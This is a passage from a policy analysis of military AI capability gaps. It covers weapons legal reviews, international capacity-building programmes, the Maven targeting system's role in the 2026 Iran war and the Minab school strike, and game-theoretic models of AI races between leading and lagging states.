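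Argüello wrote that no state "holds all the cards", since even the most advanced rely on private companies for models, cloud computing and specialist staff. But a large customer can bargain for audit rights and switch suppliers more easily than a small one.

### How many states can review or regulate what they buy

By the usual count, fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews of weapons, although more than 170 are parties to the treaty that requires them. Buchan repeated this figure in 2026 from a 2019 commentary and did not explain how the countries were counted. Two of the known reviewers, Israel and the United States, are not parties, so at most about one party in ten is known to comply. The true number may be higher, since a state can review weapons without announcing it, and the figure is at least seven years old.

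An earlier survey, SIPRI (2017), had a clearer method but a narrower scope. It found that "only a very limited number of states" were known to have a formal review mechanism, and published the procedures of nine, based on their answers to a questionnaire. The nine were Belgium, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. All are wealthy, and several build advanced weapons themselves. Neither source gives the number of states that could review an AI system, which is probably smaller.

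The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026) found that 54 of the 73 countries it follows (74%) had a strategy or policy on military AI on 9 June 2026. The other 19 had some documented military AI activity but no such document. The count is generous because it includes national AI strategies that merely have security implications. The sample is skewed towards countries with large armed forces or known AI projects, and it omits well over a hundred countries, including the United States and China, so the 74% share is a poor guide to the world as a whole.

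A policy may also have little practical effect. MacKenzie's *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compared defence AI policies in 45 countries. The group found that much of the policy is guidance or political signalling, with no binding requirements for buying or deploying systems. It also found that countries in the Global South lag in adopting such policies.

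None of these sources counts the states that buy AI they cannot test. The tracker lists countries' foreign suppliers, budgets and troop numbers, but not their test ranges or engineers. Argüello described no particular purchase, and the consultations recorded what officials expected and feared, mostly without naming their countries. The evidence that buyers lack testing capacity is fairly good, since many of them say so, but showing that a specific purchase caused harm would require a documented case that includes the contract, the tests and the outcome.

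### The help on offer

Much of the available help is written guidance or short training. UNIDIR issued its draft guidelines in October 2024 and still called them a draft in 2026. It also runs an online map of national policies, the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Portal* (UNIDIR, 2024). *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) helped governments prepare the views that the Secretary-General had requested. UNIDIR also brings women diplomats to Geneva for a week of training on AI, according to Opportunities for Africans, a website that advertised the 2026 course. These products mainly help a ministry write a strategy or take part in a negotiation. The guidelines recommend that states invest in test environments, but they cannot supply the engineers needed to run them.

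Legal reviewers can share their methods in a more specialised forum. The Australian government convened expert meetings on the review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that government experts at the Geneva meeting explained how their countries conduct reviews. The aim was to improve national practice through voluntary sharing. It is unknown whether more states now conduct reviews, because the usual count of states that do so predates all three meetings.

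The largest new commitment is UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which opened on 17 June 2026. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), its directors promised research, dialogue and practical support, including training and guidance for national AI and defence strategies. Robin Geiss, who heads UNIDIR, said the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). This support is unusually broad, given that Russia and the United States both voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI.

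The centre's web page lists a team of eight below the director and names testing and evaluation among its subjects. It gives no budget, no number of officials trained and no evaluation of the centre's work, though a programme less than six months old could hardly have shown results yet. In October 2026 UNIDIR announced a forum within the centre. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) describes the forum's three tasks as voluntary guidelines for companies, a shared vocabulary and work on misuse by armed groups. None of these would give a buyer its own test team, though the guidelines could help buyers indirectly if they led companies to disclose how they test their products.

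### Whether help spreads military capability

Some critics would object that helping armies use AI responsibly also helps them use more of it. The programmes give this objection some basis. UNIDIR discussed "package deals" in which a supplier provides a system with training and technical assistance, and told states to weigh the risk of proliferation against fair access for responsible actors. In the 2025 consultations, some participants wanted capacity-building to include technology transfer. Others, from all regions, feared that AI would reach armed groups and criminal gangs, which could get it from a well-equipped army with poor security.

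A related objection concerns legitimacy. Several states, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, told Afina that presenting greater lethality as an "opportunity" of AI contradicts the idea of responsibility. A training course on responsible targeting might make the purchase of a targeting system seem legitimate by treating it as already decided. A government could also use a lawyer's signature on a legal review to deflect criticism of a system that nobody had seriously examined.

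The usual reply is that testing and legal skills can be taught separately from weapons. The Australian meetings support this, since governments there shared their review methods without supplying the weapons under review. Testers could learn to measure false alarms by practising on civilian software that counts lorries. Argüello suggested starting with exercises and peer reviews that reveal nothing sensitive.

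The reply works well against the fear that help will hand over equipment, but less well against the wider fear that it will make the army more capable. An army that finds a 5% false-alarm rate can reject the software, but it can also have the supplier retrain the software on local footage and end up with a more effective targeting system. Better testing then both protects farmers and strengthens the army. Donors who object to strengthening the army will have to choose their partners carefully, especially where the same forces police their own population.

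Withholding help would not stop the purchases, however. Nineteen countries in the tracker have gone ahead with military AI activity without a policy. Without assistance, such states would probably be trained by the seller, which has little reason to teach a customer how to reject its product. Independent help is easier to defend if it equips states to reject a system, with test teams that can fail it and lawyers who can restrict or prohibit its use. A donor could later check whether the teams and lawyers had ever done so.

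## The 2026 Iran war and the gap between militaries

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran's government had warned the United Nations of an "AI divide" the year before, and both attackers had for years used AI to find targets. The war is therefore a useful case for studying the capability gap, although AI was only one of the attackers' advantages.

### How the Maven system works

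A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or courses of action to human commanders. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify possible militant hideouts in drone footage, and Palantir later extended the software to many other kinds of data.

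Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can ask it for a list of targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. It then proposes which unit should attack, from what direction and with what weapon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the officer can compare the options by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the attack from the same screen. Afterwards the system reviews damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike.

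In late 2024, Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic, became part of Maven. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other AI companies to replace it.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages one target every 86 seconds, though many teams worked at once and planners had probably chosen some of the targets before the war. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Five people cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said Israel's forces also used Maven.

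American commanders credited AI with much of this speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said it had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. A general said that threat warnings now reached cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Both officers were praising their own side's tools, and neither estimated how many targets their forces would have hit without AI.

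### Iran's side of the gap

Little is publicly known about Iran's military AI, and Klare's account of AI in the war describes only American systems. Outsiders therefore cannot measure the gap in AI directly. The first weeks of the war were lopsided, but aircraft, missiles and satellites also contributed to that.

Iran has also kept fighting, so a large lead in finding targets did not settle the war. O'Connor reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, although Cooper had reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

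### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cites an official who said a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault.

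The Iranian school hit in the strike had once been part of a military base. Satellite images showed that its watchtowers were gone, its walls were painted blue and pink, and it had three public entrances and a sports field. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target when they reached Central Command, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a *New York Times* article republished by the Oman Observer. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Targeting staff missed the analyst's note, and the computer systems involved did not exchange information, according to The Decoder, which cited the *Los Angeles Times*.

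Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's target-development platform contained such warnings.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as one of the causes, and that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Earlier, in March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and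 stale data, and officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause.

Palantir may be right about its software, and the investigators may also be right that staff relied on it too much. If a database lists a school as a naval building, a system that draws on the database can recommend the school as a target without malfunctioning. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error. Wes Bryant, a senior targeting analyst at the Pentagon until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic standards, because the first imagery a targeter receives is "just the start".

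A test of how well Maven recognises objects in images would probably have missed this fault, because it came from an old record. Testers would also have had to examine the records and check whether reviewers had enough time to question them.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry into the school strike by 26 November. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official later told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further study, according to Egypt Independent. In May, Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Most public information about the findings comes from unnamed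 officials.

Poor records may make AI's role hard to establish even with the inquiry's findings. A military spokesperson said that the United States has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Pathways to Action recommends audit trails that are meant to show whether AI was used in a given strike.

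### What one war can establish

The harm at Minab fell on the weaker side. Iran could not correct the American record or question the officers who relied on it, and it cannot compel the Pentagon to publish its findings. Small Caribbean states had made a similar complaint about larger partners using AI on their territory, though those operations took place in peacetime and with the small states' consent.

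The strike also weakens the assumption that the danger comes mainly from states without good institutions. The United States has engineers, weapons lawyers and a formal legal review process, and Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent such accidents. These institutions may have prevented many other errors, but they did not prevent this one. A state that helps others build test teams and review offices therefore also needs to consider whether commanders in a hurry will listen to them.

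The effect of AI itself is much harder to determine. The United States had overwhelming firepower in Korea and Vietnam without today's AI. It also killed civilians by mistake without it, as when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Superior aircraft, missiles and intelligence could explain much of what happened in 2026, and there is no similar campaign without AI to compare it with. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, with or without AI.

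Earlier uses of Maven raise the same difficulty. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that introducing the system in Somalia in 2017 reduced civilian harm. That counts against claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but it does not prove that AI caused any deaths.

The war also cannot show whether the gap made war more likely. The United States had been far stronger than Iran for decades, so its superiority alone cannot explain why the war began in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy the month before, and AI might have made leaders more confident. To show that it did, a historian would need to know what leaders believed when they decided to attack, and how leaders in similar disputes behaved when the gap was smaller.

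### Does imbalance cause instability?

The Secretary-General's report suggested that imbalances could increase instability but did not explain why. One possible explanation is that a state with a large lead may be tempted to attack because it expects a quick and easy victory. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a nuclear example much like Pakistan's warning to the United Nations about pre-emptive strikes. Feldstein's criticism of American leaders suggests that overconfidence can add to the temptation.

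Fear of falling behind could also cause a war, because a state that expects its rival's lead to grow may prefer to fight now. It may instead rush its own systems into service, a possibility that the REAIM texts leave out of their argument about risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that falling behind encourages this kind of haste. Participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also reacted to their opponent's last move. A defence ministry has more at stake than a player in an experiment, and more people who can object, so the result is better evidence for the general mechanism than for how any particular government would act.

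Others have long argued that a clear lead keeps the peace. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski held that the stronger state need not fight to get what it wants, while the weaker would be foolish to try. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out this argument to question its use in support of an AI race. The Iran war fits Organski's argument poorly, since American superiority neither prevented the war nor persuaded Iran to give in, but one exception does not refute a general tendency.

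States with similar capabilities may also race harder than unequal rivals. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) models a race in which states cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close in capability, and compete less if they discover they are far apart.

Cheap commercial AI might also shrink the gap between militaries before that gap causes harm, though it may do so much faster in software than in military power. Maven included a commercial language model, and a weaker state could buy or download something similar. That state would have more trouble obtaining the satellites, drones and intercepted communications that supply Maven with data, or the missiles that hit the targets.

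### A model of leaders and laggards

Stafford and colleagues test these arguments against each other with a model that compares a race with a clear leader to a tied one. Two states compete to be the first to deploy a technology that brings a decisive advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, knows its rival's level, and has a fixed chance of moving up in each period. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level.

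More capable versions of the technology are more likely to win but more dangerous. A state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge causes a disaster with probability δ₀. If it stays one level below its limit, the probability falls to δ₁. At level 3 the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, called enmity. Enmity is always below 1, so each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

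The comparison is between a gap, with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, and a tie, with both at level 2. The result depends on *e* × *p*, where *p* is the probability that an attempt with level-1 capability ends the race, in victory or disaster. For some values of the other parameters, there are two thresholds, 2δ₁ and a higher one, τ.

| Value of *e* × *p* | Which is more dangerous? |
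|---|---|
| Up to 2δ₁ | Neither, because both states wait until the technology is safe |
| Between 2δ₁ and τ | The tie |
| Above τ | The gap |

A calculation explains the lower threshold. If two tied states both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is *e*/2. A state that deploys a cautious version now ends the race with probability *p*, which reduces its expected loss by *p* × *e*/2 but adds a disaster risk of δ₁. Deploying is worthwhile only if *p* × *e*/2 exceeds δ₁, or equivalently if *e* × *p* exceeds 2δ₁. If δ₁ is 1% and *p* is 14%, deploying becomes worthwhile when enmity (*e*) exceeds about 0.14.

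A laggard at level 1 needs a stronger motive to deploy, because anything it deploys is at the limit of its knowledge and carries the larger risk δ₀. If its motive falls between the thresholds, it waits, and catching up raises the danger because both states then deploy. If its motive is above τ, it deploys despite the larger risk. Catching up then makes the race safer, since it can get the same performance at the lower risk.

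*Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore supports the claim that a gap is more dangerous than a tie only when the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard still has a fair chance of winning. A laggard too far behind to win has little reason to take the risk. Cheap AI or stolen secrets could make such a state capable enough to take it, so narrowing the gap might increase the danger.

Another result suggests that sharing safety methods can sometimes make a disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low enmity, a leader and a laggard both hold back while δ₀ is above about 20%, but both always deploy their most capable versions when it is below about 17%. Reducing δ₀ from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall risk of disaster. A much larger reduction would lower the risk. Between bitter enemies, even small reductions are more likely to help, because those states may deploy anyway.

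The model fits the Iran war poorly. It assumes a single decisive prize, but Maven improved many ordinary military tasks and did not decide the war. In the model, a disaster harms both rivals or, in an extension, mainly the state that deployed the technology. The victims at Minab were on the other side, which gives the deploying state less reason for caution than either version assumes. It is also unknown whether Iran is a capable laggard in military AI or too far behind to compete.

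Stafford and colleagues warned against treating their results as a general rule for widening or narrowing gaps. In some races, outsiders could reduce the danger either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead, and reducing enmity might work better than either. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examined a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for winning are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.
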